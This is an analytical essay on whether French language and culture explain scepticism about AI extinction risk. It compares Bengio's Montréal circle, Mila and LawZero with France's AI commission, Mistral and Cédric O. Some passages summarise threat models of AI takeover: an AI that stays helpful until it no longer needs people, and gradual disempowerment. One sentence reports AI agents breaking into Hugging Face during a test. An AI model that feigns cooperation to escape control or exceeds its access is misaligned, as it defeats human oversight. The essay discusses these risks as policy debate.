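Most of the possible causes were in place by 2017. Montréal had public money, an institute, safety-minded students and an American funder interested in existential risk, but nobody there built a laboratory to work on that risk for the next six years. Bengio changed his mind about the risk in 2023, and LawZero opened a little over two years later.

ChatGPT complicates this because it changed conditions everywhere, as governments began founding safety institutes and donors became more willing to pay for research. Comparing Montréal with other Canadian cities partly accounts for this. The federal strategy that funded Mila also supported the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton, and all three cities received the same news about AI.

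Edmonton's most eminent AI scientist, Richard Sutton, thinks people should welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humanity, and the city has no equivalent of LawZero. Toronto has no such laboratory on the same scale, although Hinton lives there and is as alarmed as Bengio. Hinton left Google at 75 to speak freely, whereas Bengio was 59, ran a large institute and wanted to continue doing research. Three cities are a very small sample, but they suggest that public money and a famous scientist's alarm are not enough unless the scientist also decides to start a laboratory.

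Bengio could attract donors in a way that a junior researcher with the same idea could not. Years before LawZero, when Google gave C$4.5 million for AI research in Montréal, Investissement Québec's *Google invests 4.5 million dollars in AI research in Montreal* credited him with putting the city ahead of its competitors.

Bengio also needed the institute and the researchers that Québec had funded. LawZero works on the second floor of Mila's building, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, sits on its board. Many of LawZero's researchers have ties to Mila, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Some of the people Québec paid to train for industry now work on controlling the AI that companies build.

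Most of LawZero's early donors were American, and Québec's government is not among the main backers that LawZero and the press have named. Several of the donors had funded work on existential risk before, and they belong to the network that French sceptics and LeCun regard with suspicion. Their money probably had more effect on how much Bengio could do about AI risk than on whether he was concerned about it.

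If French scepticism about AI risk has institutional causes, a French-speaking society's institutions should begin to shift once it has one eminent scientist who is worried about that risk. This prediction has been about half right in Québec. Bengio created a new institution and won federal support for it, but the province still funds AI for economic reasons, and Mila's priorities have changed little.

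### Montréal if Bengio had stayed calm

What would have happened if Bengio had reacted to ChatGPT as LeCun did is a matter of judgement. Mila would almost certainly exist at about its present size, because the province and CIFAR built it for other reasons. The Declaration was already five years old. Canada would probably still have founded a safety institute, since its allies were doing so and Hinton was warning the public, and some of the institute's grants would have gone to Montréal. Mila would probably also be working on chatbots and suicide.

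LawZero would very probably not exist. Another researcher in Montréal might have started something smaller, but donors looking to fund a new safety laboratory would more likely have chosen the San Francisco area or London, where many more people already did this work. Canada and Germany would have supported other AI projects. A reasonable guess is that Montréal would have a few dozen people working on existential risk in scattered university groups, and that outsiders would know the city for deep learning and AI ethics.

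If Bengio had been a prominent sceptic, commentators might have cited Québec as further evidence that French speakers dismiss the danger of AI, even though its language, schools and public institutions would have been the same.

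## How widely is Bengio's concern shared in Québec?

In July 2023, three of Bengio's colleagues at Mila argued in print that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority, although Bengio had signed a statement saying that it should. That summer, a team of social scientists based mainly in Montréal interviewed AI researchers from across Canada and found that most of them were sceptical too.

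### Interviews with 19 researchers

Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues invited 89 specialists and interviewed 19 for *Sciences et dissonances*, a 2024 report from the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a Québec research university. The interviews were held by video and lasted one to three hours. Going by the report's percentages, 12 of the 19 worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nine were in Québec, four in Ontario, three in Alberta, two in British Columbia and one in the Maritime provinces.

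Most of these experts doubted talk of existential risk and preferred to discuss specific problems they thought manageable. They worried somewhat about lost jobs and military uses, but pointed out that automation and computerised weapons both have a long history. One said there were "just a lot of gaps" in the argument that an AI would become too intelligent and then decide to kill everyone. The same expert was more afraid that people would give AI jobs it was not clever enough to do.

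Surprisingly few members of Mila or of Toronto's Vector Institute replied to the invitation. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues suspect that people who were already unhappy about Canadian AI research were more willing to spend hours talking about it, and that those who benefit from current funding were less willing. They do not say exactly how many participants were sceptics. If 14 were, sceptics could make up anywhere from 16% to 94% of the 89 people invited, depending on what the 70 who did not take part believed.

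The answers are not sorted by province either, so the nine researchers in Québec may have been more or less sceptical than the other ten. The quotations allow a rough comparison by language. The two passages about Bengio's and Hinton's warnings quote seven interviewees, four in English and three in French. Both groups include critics, and the one clear defender of the two men spoke French. This person thought they meant well and that nobody else in the world had raised "red or orange" flags. Seven people are too few to show much, but nothing they said suggests that the French speakers were more sceptical.

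### Alarm as a way of raising money

Several interviewees thought money motivated the warnings. One said that people like Hinton "stand to earn a lot of money" if they can convince others that AI is frightening. Another thought a pause would help the leading companies by preventing others from catching up. One interviewee was also suspicious of LeCun, citing his strong reactions to mild criticism of AI as an example of how researchers fear for their "cushy jobs" and corporate sponsorship. If money motivates both Bengio and LeCun, it cannot by itself explain why they disagree.

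One French-speaking interviewee blamed local culture, calling the rock-star treatment of scientists in Montréal "extrêmement québécois" ("extremely Québécois") and saying that spectacle brings in good press, grants and publications. Culture is thus supposed to explain alarm in Québec and the lack of it in France. But rock-star treatment would amplify whatever the scientist believed. Bengio was already famous in Montréal in 2016, when he told an audience there that AI would bring the next industrial revolution.

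The same interviewee compared famous AI researchers to priests who mediate between ordinary people and an all-powerful outside force. Supporters of the secularism explanation could cite this person, but this is only one interviewee, who also supplied most of the harshest French quotations in the passage on Bengio and Hinton.

Chartier-Edwards and colleagues hint at a connection, finding it interesting that Québec granted Mila C$21 million on 13 April 2023, 22 days after Bengio backed the pause. The timing alone does not show a motive, since Mila had been receiving provincial money for years and would probably have received another grant whatever Bengio did that spring.

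The timing does not fit in this case. According to the decree in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2023), the cabinet authorised the grant on 22 March 2023, the day the 22-day count starts. The minister had already attached a draft agreement to his recommendation, and a grant of this size also needed a recommendation from the province's Treasury Board. Officials must therefore have been working on it before the pause letter came out. The first C$7 million was for a financial year that ended nine days after the cabinet's decision, which is a more ordinary reason for signing in late March.

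The money came from an innovation strategy for 2022–2027, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's press release of 12 April, *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023). The province had budgeted for that strategy before ChatGPT existed. The decree lists the grant's purposes as running costs, a university research network and training, though this does not rule out private lobbying by Bengio. Mila (2023) added that the grant would help to speed up companies' adoption of AI, which does not suggest that the province awarded it because Bengio had alarmed ministers about AI. At C$7 million a year, the grant was also less than half the yearly average of the C$80 million that Mila had expected from the province in 2018.

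### Three of Bengio's colleagues object

The best-argued scepticism in Montréal came from inside Mila. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Richards teaches at McGill, Lajoie and Sridhar teach at the Université de Montréal, as Bengio does, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google.

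They begin with evolution, because people who fear AI often say that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Richards and his co-authors reply that intelligence is not what decides such events. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably cleverer than plants. When one species does wipe out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. The essay takes these in turn for AI:

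- Resources: people supply AI with its electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligent AI would see that it needed them and would have a reason to keep them alive, just as people have a reason to keep the plants that make their oxygen.
- Hunting: an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to build weapons that work in this way.
- Environment: AI's carbon emissions are tiny beside those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

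An AI might no longer need people if machines ran every mine, port, power station and chip factory. Richards and colleagues think such an economy is far off, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. Each major step towards it would also be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

Critics of the essay replied that AI depends on people only for now. Companies and governments have good reasons to automate one step after another, since whoever does so first gains an advantage over rivals. An AI that planned well could be helpful until it no longer needed anybody, so people might pass the checkpoints without noticing anything wrong. The critics also thought the Devonian plants were a poor guide. Intelligence may have mattered little for most of the history of life, but humans came to dominate other species by planning and making tools, and have driven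 some species to extinction without malice.

A species can be needed without being in charge. Farmers need cattle and make sure they do not die out, but the cattle have no say in how the farm runs. The evolutionary argument addresses only extinction, not loss of control.

The essay's other main argument, about priorities, compares the case for alarm to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. This is a good objection to anyone who reasons that way, but the formula in Bengio's 2023 FAQ uses ordinary probabilities and gives a small result when the inputs are small. Richards and colleagues also argue that most AI researchers would not want governments to stop AI research or control it like nuclear weapons, so at some level these researchers cannot believe in the danger. Bengio, at least, is consistent, since he had asked for a pause and now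 wants licensing modelled on that of nuclear energy.

In September 2023 the three Mila researchers told an interviewer, who was more worried about AI than they were, that they objected to making extinction a global priority but did not deny every risk. Richards was happy for people to study the subject, hold conferences and get grants, but he did not want it to have the status of climate change, with every government paying for it and every researcher expected to think about it. He argued that politicians remember only a few points from any briefing, and that extinction would crowd out the advice not to use biased models for mortgage decisions. Lajoie complained that when he doubted extinction, people treated him as if he were denying other serious harms.

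Sridhar's objection was about remedies. She said everyone knows that cutting emissions limits climate change, but that experts disagree about whether a pause would make AI any safer. Someone could accept this objection to a particular policy and still think the risk of extinction is quite high.

Richards also distrusted numerical estimates like those Bengio's FAQ asks for. He argued that if palaeontologists have hardly any evidence about a dinosaur's colour, polling them for probabilities only makes their ignorance look scientific. He suspected that some recent converts had changed their minds too much because the new models surprised them. Bengio is an obvious candidate, since he describes being surprised in this way.

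These are sceptics of the "too speculative to guide policy" kind, like the French government's AI commission. But unlike most sceptics, Richards said what would change his mind. He thought AI in 2023 was where climate science had been in the 1970s, and said he would make safety a priority once the evidence was as good as it was for climate around 2000.

### Philosophers and social scientists

Bengio initiated a panel on the risks of AI that included people who disagreed with him. It took place at Mila on 14 August 2023. He and five other participants later wrote out their answers for Obvia, IVADO and Mila's *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024). Obvia is a Québec research network on the social effects of AI, and IVADO is a research consortium led by the Université de Montréal.

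Three participants besides Bengio described what they saw as the main risks, and none gave loss of control as much weight as he did. Sonja Solomun, who works on media and democracy at McGill, focused on the power of a handful of companies, which also worries Bengio.

Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill, was the most explicit sceptic. He wrote that recent progress gave no reason to think an uncontrollable superintelligence "imminent, or even likely". He had chaired Québec's public commission on the ethics of science and technology since 2017, so this was not a fringe opinion. But he thought current systems urgently needed binding regulation and called for "robust state interventionism".

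Maclure's reasons are partly connected to French thought. He doubts that a machine without living cells can have all the properties we associate with intelligence, and he cites a theory that thinking depends on having a body and acting in an environment. He notes that the theory draws on German and French phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. This is a more specific link between French ideas and scepticism than anything in LeCun's speeches. But the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already using phenomenology to criticise AI in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers in many countries now work on the theory in English.

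The argument also does not refute Bengio's main worry. Maclure stresses that machines have no will of their own, but Bengio's case never depended on their having one.

The participant who worked in France was less dismissive than Maclure. Caroline Lequesne, a law professor at the Université Côte d'Azur, described the darkest scenarios as possible, "even probable", but not yet proven. She thought governments should guard against them without spending all their political energy on doing so, because that would sacrifice the present to "a hypothetical future". If the residence version of the cultural explanation were right, she should have been the more sceptical of the two. However, a single pair proves very little, and her conclusion about priorities is close to Richards's.

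Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke, wanted an international regime for AI modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which resembles Bengio's position. But he was concerned about governments copying each other's cyberweapons, and he did not discuss an AI escaping control. His support for nuclear-style rules is therefore not evidence that he shares Bengio's fear of extinction.

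Bengio, Maclure, Loiseau and Lequesne all wrote their answers in French, so the most worried participant and the most sceptical one shared a language as well as a city.

### Researchers who work for companies

Company scientists and executives in Canada were often more scornful than the academics. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) reported that Nicole Janssen, co-head of the Edmonton company AltaML, found the extinction statement "outlandish". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Toronto company Cohere, feared that worries "informed by science fiction" would drown out real concerns. He thought superhuman AI was entirely possible, but said it could kill everyone only if people gave it access to nearly all of society's most sensitive systems, which he found "virtually unthinkable".

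None of these executives worked in Montréal. Their companies were in English-speaking cities, yet they used the same phrases as Mensch in France. If scepticism is about as common in Edmonton and Toronto as in Montréal, finding it in Montréal is almost no evidence that the French language causes it. An institutional explanation fits better, since all the executives sold AI. But Janssen also said a meeting that June between the deputy prime minister, Bengio, Hinton and several company heads was less divided than people might have expected.

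Joëlle Pineau is the best-known example from Montréal itself. In 2023 she was a vice-president at Meta and divided her time between the company and McGill, an arrangement Chartier-Edwards and colleagues mention as one of many links between Québec's universities and industry. In June 2023 Pineau complained that people who treat extinction as infinitely bad make it impossible to discuss any other outcome rationally. The same argument from Pascal's wager appeared in the Noema essay a month later.

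Pineau was already familiar with the subject, having shared in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Working at Meta may have influenced her view, but three university researchers published much the same argument with a co-author from Google. In 2025 she left Meta and became chief AI officer at Cohere. Her move is a poor test of whether pay shapes opinion, because she went from LeCun's employer to Gomez's company.

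### Have they changed their minds?

Nearly all of this evidence dates from a few months in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Bengio himself had been calm about the risk less than a year before. Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same questions since. Some may have become more worried as AI improved, and others may have concluded that three more years without a catastrophe proved them right.

Richards's 2023 predictions have had mixed results. He expected collections of specialised AI services to arrive before agents with broad goals, but by 2026 companies were selling general-purpose agents, some of which had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He also expected robots to lag behind software, and they still do. No country has yet reached his largest checkpoint, automating everything from the mine to the data centre, but the break-in weakens the assumption that people will stay in control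 until one does.

David Krueger, the former student of Bengio's who ran safety meetups at Mila, has returned to the city as a professor at the Université de Montréal, and he has argued against relying on checkpoints. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he and five co-authors argue that people could lose control without any sudden takeover. In their account, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments rely on AI because their rivals do. Each step looks reasonable, but as the economy and the state depend less on people, people lose the power that being necessary gave them. If they are right, a checkpoint will not help much, because most people will want to go through it.

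In September 2025 Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's AI research group in Montréal, succeeded Bengio as Mila's scientific director. Larochelle wrote his doctorate under Bengio, so the change was not a rejection of him, but Bengio no longer speaks as the person who directs Mila's research.

### Province, institute or circle

Québec's politicians show little sign of alarm about extinction. On the day of the C$21 million announcement, the innovation spokesman of Québec's Opposition officielle (2023) met Mila's researchers and then called for a public debate on the future of AI, so that Quebecers would understand what its development involved. The request was reasonable, but it isn't evidence that he was worried about existential risk. The government continued to fund AI as a source of growth.

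Mila's members also disagree with one another. Only three of its professors wrote the essay, but they suffered no obvious harm for contradicting its founder. The institute also has strong ties to industry, with 119 industrial partnerships in its 2022–23 report. Most of its members have never said publicly what they think about extinction, and counting their silence for either side would be a mistake.

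Québec's reputation as a centre of concern about AI risk, then, rests mostly on Bengio and the people around him. This group looked larger than it was because Bengio held so many positions. In 2023 he was a professor, scientific director of both Mila and IVADO, co-director of the CIFAR programme, and co-chair of the federal government's advisory council on AI. He had also helped to found Obvia. A journalist or minister who consulted four institutions in Québec's AI world could easily have heard from Bengio each time. The scholars Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras describe this world as "tissé serré", or tightly knit.

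The group has grown since then, mainly through LawZero, but it is still tiny compared with Mila. It also includes people who did not get their views from Bengio, such as Krueger, who was worried years before Bengio was. Even so, citing Bengio and Québec as separate counterexamples to the cultural explanation largely counts Bengio twice.

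## Is Québec a fair comparison for France?

If the French language, or a heritage that all French speakers share, makes people sceptical about existential risk, then Québec, where about three-quarters of people grew up speaking French, should be sceptical too. Finding sceptics there is not enough to support this explanation, because English-speaking countries also have plenty of them. French speakers in Québec would have to be more sceptical than English speakers in the rest of Canada, who live under the same federal government and whose researchers apply for the same federal grants. That comparison tests the effect of language. Comparing Québec with France shows what else might be making French officials and founders sceptical.

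### Schools, religion and working language

Québec and France share less heritage than it might seem. France gave up Canada in 1763, before it founded most of the institutions that supposedly teach its elite to demand proofs. The École normale supérieure and the École polytechnique opened in 1794, and Napoleon created the lycées in 1802. Quebecers finish secondary school at about 17 and usually spend two years at a cégep, a public college, before university. Few of them sit anything like the French competitive examinations. The two systems are similar in requiring philosophy. Every student at a French-language cégep takes three philosophy courses, and the subject is also compulsory in the last year of the lycée, so if reading Descartes at 18 made people sceptical, it would do so in both places.

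Secularism is a closer match, but only a recent one. In 2019 Québec banned teachers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and its politicians call the principle *laïcité*, as the French do. But Québec's public school boards were Catholic or Protestant until 1998, whereas French state schools have been secular since the 1880s. Most of Québec's senior AI researchers who grew up there therefore went through a religious school system. If they turn out not to see talk of superintelligence as religious prophecy, someone who favours the secularism explanation can reply that their schooling wasn't secular.

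AI researchers in Paris and Montréal both publish mainly in English, because the leading conferences and journals use it. Mila also links a French-language university with an English-language one. Even Québec social scientists who study AI often work in English. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues explain in *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), a study of Canadian press coverage published by INRS in Québec, that they wrote it in English for their international partners, then translated it with DeepL and revised the French. So if the French language influences what AI researchers think, it probably does so through school, newspapers and politics more than through their work.

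Montréal has had much closer ties than Paris to the British and American networks of people who worry about existential risk. American money for safety research reached Mila in 2017, and the British government chose Bengio to lead the international report on AI safety. France's AI safety community had only about twenty people in mid-2024. These ties may not have caused Montréal's concern, though, since many of them exist because of Bengio. A funder looking for a famous deep learning researcher would have found one in Montréal whatever language he spoke.

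### What France had at stake

Mistral gave French officials something to lose from strict rules on advanced AI. Investors valued the company at about $2 billion in December 2023, and Pouget recalls that France almost sank the European Union's AI Act by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful systems. The sums that the French AI commission wanted were also much larger than Québec's. Its €5 billion a year would have come to nearly €75 a year for every person in France, while Québec's 2022 plan for AI came to about C$25 per Quebecer in total. (The French figure was a request, and Ottawa also spends money on AI in Québec.)

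Cédric O, a former digital minister, left the government in May 2022 and co-founded Mistral in April 2023. In May 2026 he explained the French position under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He said that without Mistral the French would have to work with the big American companies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He wanted Mistral to supply the French army, and warned that the American government could decide tomorrow to "turn off the lights".

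O also said that fear of AI had led to rules he disliked. After "Elon Musk's letter", he said, the European Commission decided it urgently had to regulate large models. He presumably meant the pause letter of March 2023, which Bengio also signed. O objected that Europe was regulating the technology itself for the first time, when it should regulate uses. He borrowed a comparison from Luc Julia, who had sat with him on the French AI commission, and said that no rules govern hammers, but you may not hit anyone with one. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where you will strike. She was thinking of the algorithms that choose what people see online, but her answer applies even better to AI agents.

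O still thought AI was important. He compared it to steam and electricity, and said that AI and the environment were the only two subjects people should be talking about. Somebody who believes AI will determine which countries are powerful has a strong reason to want a French AI company, and every warning that leads to a rule makes such a company harder to build.

### The commission and its conflicts of interest

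O, Mensch and LeCun all sat on the commission that judged existential risk too speculative to guide policy. Mensch ran Mistral, O held shares in it through his consulting firm, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. A French counter-report criticised the commission for conflicts of interest. All three had ties to companies that strict rules on large models would affect, while advising the government on how seriously to take the dangers that might justify such rules.

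O's case has attracted the most scrutiny. He advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, a month before the commission published its report. The official body that checks French public figures for conflicts of interest, the HATVP, had already limited what he could do in another job. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), it let him join the board of Artefact, a digital consulting firm, on two conditions:

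- He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him, or his former staff if they still held public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.
- He could not approach the government departments he had used as a minister until 20 May 2025.

These conditions applied only to his work for Artefact, so they do not show that he broke a rule by sitting on the commission while advising Mistral. But someone can obey lobbying rules and still have a conflict of interest. The French law that the HATVP applies to former ministers defines conflicts of interest broadly, including private interests that only appear to influence someone's independence. By that standard, the complaint about the commission is reasonable.

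In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file is not a finding of wrongdoing. In February 2026 the deputy Philippe Latombe raised what was evidently the same case without naming O, describing a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied European institutions for it. Jean Maïa, the HATVP's president, answered that his staff forbid fewer than 10% of moves from public to private jobs and allow 75% with conditions. He also conceded that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP can enforce its conditions, according to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026).

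O says his opinions never depended on his job. When Chatelain suggested that people speak differently for a state and for a company, he replied that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" and offered to send her quotations to prove it. He also wanted stricter rules on AI products for children, although his new company sells educational AI to parents. This is decent evidence that he does not simply follow his financial interests.

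Still, O's consistency is weaker evidence than he suggests. As a minister he was responsible for helping French technology companies grow, and as a co-founder of Mistral he had shares in one, so he had reason in both jobs to oppose rules that might hold such companies back. By his own account, the provisions he most dislikes entered the AI Act in September 2023, sixteen months after he left office, which means he cannot have had an official position on them as a minister.

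The conflicts of interest make the commission poor evidence about French culture, because several members had a commercial reason to reach the conclusion that people attribute to their Frenchness. They do not show that the commission was wrong or that its members were insincere. Its defenders can also point out that it needed people who knew how to build AI, and that members without an AI company agreed with them. One was the economist Philippe Aghion, who chaired the commission with Bouverot and put his name to the same report.

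### What Québec and Canada had at stake

Québec had no equivalent of Mistral to protect. Its best-known AI start-up, Element AI, sold itself to an American company in 2020. The province did have researchers, Mila and the laboratories that foreign companies had opened nearby. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues describe Canadian researchers as short of money and computing power in a field that American industry dominates. Strict rules on the largest models would have fallen mainly on companies in California. Concern about AI risk therefore threatened local economic interests less in Montréal than in Paris, though it still threatened some, since some of those companies employ Montréalers and give money to Mila.

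Canada's nearest equivalent to Mistral is Cohere, in Toronto, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, sounds much like Mensch on extinction. He told Snyder in April 2023 that people are "fantastic storytellers" who latch on to memorable stories about the future, and he thought beliefs about extinction relied on very unlikely scenarios. Snyder gives the example of an AI that emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory to acquire a physical form. Mike Murchison, who ran the Toronto chatbot company Ada, did not dismiss safety, but wanted policy to focus on productivity too and to give Canadian developers an edge. Both founders worked in English and had much the same commercial interests as Mensch, so commercial interests fit the pattern better than language does.

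Canada's federal government also wanted AI mainly for economic growth. It had put more than C$1.5 billion into AI by the time Dandurand and colleagues wrote. In November 2025 Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called Ottawa's rush to produce an AI strategy "a slap in the face" to people harmed by reckless technology (Citizen Lab's *The AI Hype-Machine* (2025)). Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) criticised the finished strategy because the government would have no legal duty to publish what it did in its safety investigations.

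France appointed LeCun and Mensch to its commission, while Bengio co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. Canada still did not make extinction the centre of its policy, so the choice of advisers cannot have mattered as much as Bengio might have hoped. But a Canadian minister who wanted to hear the case for concern could hear it from the government's own adviser.

A wish for independence from the United States need not make a government sceptical about AI risk, either. Pouget attributes France's attitude partly to this wish, but Canada's AI minister cited the same wish to justify public funding for LawZero. Both governments wanted a strong AI organisation of their own. France's leading candidate was a company that sells large models, while Canada's candidates included LawZero, a laboratory that warns against building them carelessly.

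### What the newspapers printed

Newspapers are one of the most likely ways for an attitude to spread among speakers of a language. The Shaping AI research project studied them in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. HIIG's *Shaping 21st Century AI* describes the project as a comparison over the ten years from 2012, when deep learning took off. The Canadian team, Dandurand and colleagues, searched five publications for articles on AI and related terms, used software to identify the main topics and the people named most often, and interviewed 14 journalists.

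The French evidence is less directly comparable. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis reviews the French and Canadian teams' results and then analyses his own collection of French articles.

| | Canada: Dandurand and colleagues | France: Tsimpoukis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2021 | January 2012 to June 2022 |
| Articles | 7,244 | 13,795 |
| Publications | *La Presse* and *Le Devoir* in French (3,447 articles); *The Globe and Mail*, *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's* in English (3,797) | Nine national newspapers |
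| Prominent people and organisations | AI researchers and their institutes | Large technology companies, politicians, carmakers, and defence and aerospace companies (2016–2019) |
| Common subjects | Business, the economy and uses of AI | Government plans, start-up funding and competition with American and Chinese companies |

The most useful evidence on the language explanation comes from within Canada, where Dandurand and colleagues found no significant differences between French-language and English-language coverage. Hinton appeared more often in the English papers and Bengio in the French ones, but the main findings held for both. Journalists writing in either language tended to present new technology enthusiastically, and one said that about 90% of the time it got a very "wow" treatment. Hardly any critics of AI appeared regularly, and no researcher who specialised in criticising AI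 had appeared more than 40 times since 2012.

Several of the same researchers developed the point in a journal article, *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023). They call AI a "cold controversy" in the established media and ask how people came to embrace such a disruptive technology so uncritically. When the Canadian newspapers did criticise AI, they usually did so in terms of ethics. Dandurand and colleagues think this suited companies that preferred voluntary principles to laws.

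French newspapers seem to have been somewhat more critical. Tsimpoukis contrasts the Canadian findings with those of a French study by Gourlet and colleagues, which mapped disputes over AI in the French press. He also found that critics in France challenged the government and industry over issues including facial recognition. Some of this contrast may come from method, because Gourlet and colleagues were looking for disputes. But the contrast is hard to reconcile with the language explanation, because French-language papers in Montréal closely resembled English-language papers in Toronto, apparently more than they resembled papers in Paris.

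Tsimpoukis also found that government and industry strongly influenced French coverage. In 2016–2019, about 23% of the press material concerned official announcements, conferences and support for start-ups. His sample exaggerates this influence a little, since more than half of his articles came from three business publications. The influence is also not unique to France. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from research on the media generally that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI.

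Warnings about AI reached the French press in 2015, eight years before the extinction statement, through an open letter about autonomous weapons whose supporters included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. These warnings from English-speaking celebrities did lead to articles about risk.

Both studies end before ChatGPT's release, and neither measured how often newspapers took the risk of extinction seriously. They show that French-language and English-language journalists in Canada covered AI similarly while the subject was becoming familiar. The two groups could have diverged in 2023, when Bengio became alarmed. He was already well known in Québec's French-language papers, so his warnings probably reached French-speaking readers there at least as easily as they reached anyone else in Canada.

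### What a useful poll would need

The French polls discussed earlier do not allow this comparison. The 2023 Ipsos figures that the commission quoted compared the French with Americans and Chinese, and the 2026 OpinionWay poll covered only the French. A Canadian average would not help much either, since more than three-quarters of Canadians live outside Québec.

The poll would need the same question in both places and a separate result for Québec. If a pollster questions 1,000 people each in France and Canada, a usual sample size, only about 220 of the Canadians will be Quebecers. For answers near 50%, the standard error of the difference between France and Québec is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/220), or about 3.7 percentage points, so only a gap of more than about seven points would clearly exceed chance. Comparing Quebecers with the other 780 Canadians requires a gap of about the same size. A poll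 of this kind could therefore easily miss a modest effect of language.

The wording matters as much as the numbers, and the question would have to mention extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One advantage of comparing France with Québec is that people in both can answer exactly the same question in French. Comparing Quebecers with other Canadians requires a translation, and a small difference in wording, such as "fear" instead of "concern", could look like a cultural difference.

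Even a very good poll would measure the public, and not the officials and founders whose scepticism needs explaining.

### Language, schooling and life in France

The language explanation predicts more scepticism among French speakers than among their English-speaking neighbours, but so far this comparison has shown no such gap. Québec has many expert sceptics, but so do Toronto and Edmonton. The few interviews that allow a comparison by language do not show French speakers to be more sceptical, and French- and English-language newspapers treated AI similarly. Each of these results is weak, and the press results concern AI in general, but all of them count against the explanation and none depends on Bengio.

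French could encourage scepticism while Quebecers hear so much English that the effect disappears. But then language couldn't explain the views of the best-known French sceptics, who have also had regular contact with English. LeCun has lived in North America for decades, and Mensch worked for DeepMind, a British company.

We can learn very little about schooling from the comparison, because most Quebecers never went to a lycée or a French selective school. Even if Québec had many researchers worried about AI risk, French schooling might still make people sceptical. Two private schools in Montréal, Collège Stanislas and Collège international Marie de France, teach the French national curriculum and prepare pupils for the baccalauréat. To test the effect of schooling, researchers could compare former pupils of these schools who went into AI with colleagues who went through Québec's own schools.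 Many of the pupils have French parents, so the fairest test would include only those whose parents grew up in Québec.

Comparing France with Québec also cannot show how French public life affects people's views, because Quebecers do not take part in it. Québec has no president who wants a European rival to Silicon Valley, and its officials do not spend their careers among the founders of Mistral. To test whether such surroundings make people sceptical, someone would have to ask Quebecers who move to Paris to work in a ministry or an AI company for their views on extinction, before they leave and again a few years later.

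## Which other French speakers break the pattern?

Yoshua Bengio left France too early to show the effects of French schooling. People who finished their education there and still worry about extinction are better counterexamples, and several of them now run AI safety organisations. Bengio's brother should also be a useful case.

### Yoshua Bengio's brother

Samy Bengio was born in Paris in 1965, a year after Yoshua, and emigrated with the family. Yoshua went to McGill, but Samy took all three of his degrees at the French-language Université de Montréal. Samy later worked in Switzerland, spent about fourteen years at Google and moved to Apple in 2021.

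The Bengio brothers had the same parents and made the same move at almost the same age. Yoshua then worked mainly for a university, and Samy for two of the world's largest technology companies. If Samy dismissed the danger, that would suggest employers influence such views, since upbringing could hardly explain the difference. If he shared Yoshua's alarm, that would be weak evidence against the pay explanation, because one brother could have influenced the other.

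Samy seems to have said nothing in public about whether AI could cause human extinction. His best-known stand was over Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher on his team. He said her dismissal had "stunned" him, and he left the company shortly afterwards. He also co-wrote *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper reporting that "reasoning" models failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. We can't infer his view of existential risk from either, so we can't yet compare it with his brother's.

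### Raised in France and worried

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is the clearest counterexample to the schooling explanation. In his CV, Segerie (2026) lists an engineering degree from the École des Ponts, which takes most of its students through the competitive examinations that supposedly teach the French elite to demand proofs. He followed it with a master's degree in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. He now runs CeSIA, the Paris safety centre that commissioned the OpinionWay poll. He has given a talk about the race towards superintelligence and the growing gap between what AI can do and people's means of controlling it, according to ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?*

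Segerie was teaching a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence in 2022, before Bengio became alarmed, so his concern did not come from Bengio's change of mind. He and Bengio have since been co-authors on two 2025 papers about international cooperation on AI.

That course now runs at ENS Paris-Saclay and at the École normale supérieure in Paris, where Bouverot and Mensch studied. CeSIA described its courses as the only accredited ones on AI safety in France. Students at the school that is supposed to produce sceptics can therefore earn credit for studying how AI might escape control. Segerie also founded ML4Good, whose training camps have run more than twenty times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Former participants work at both LawZero and Mistral.

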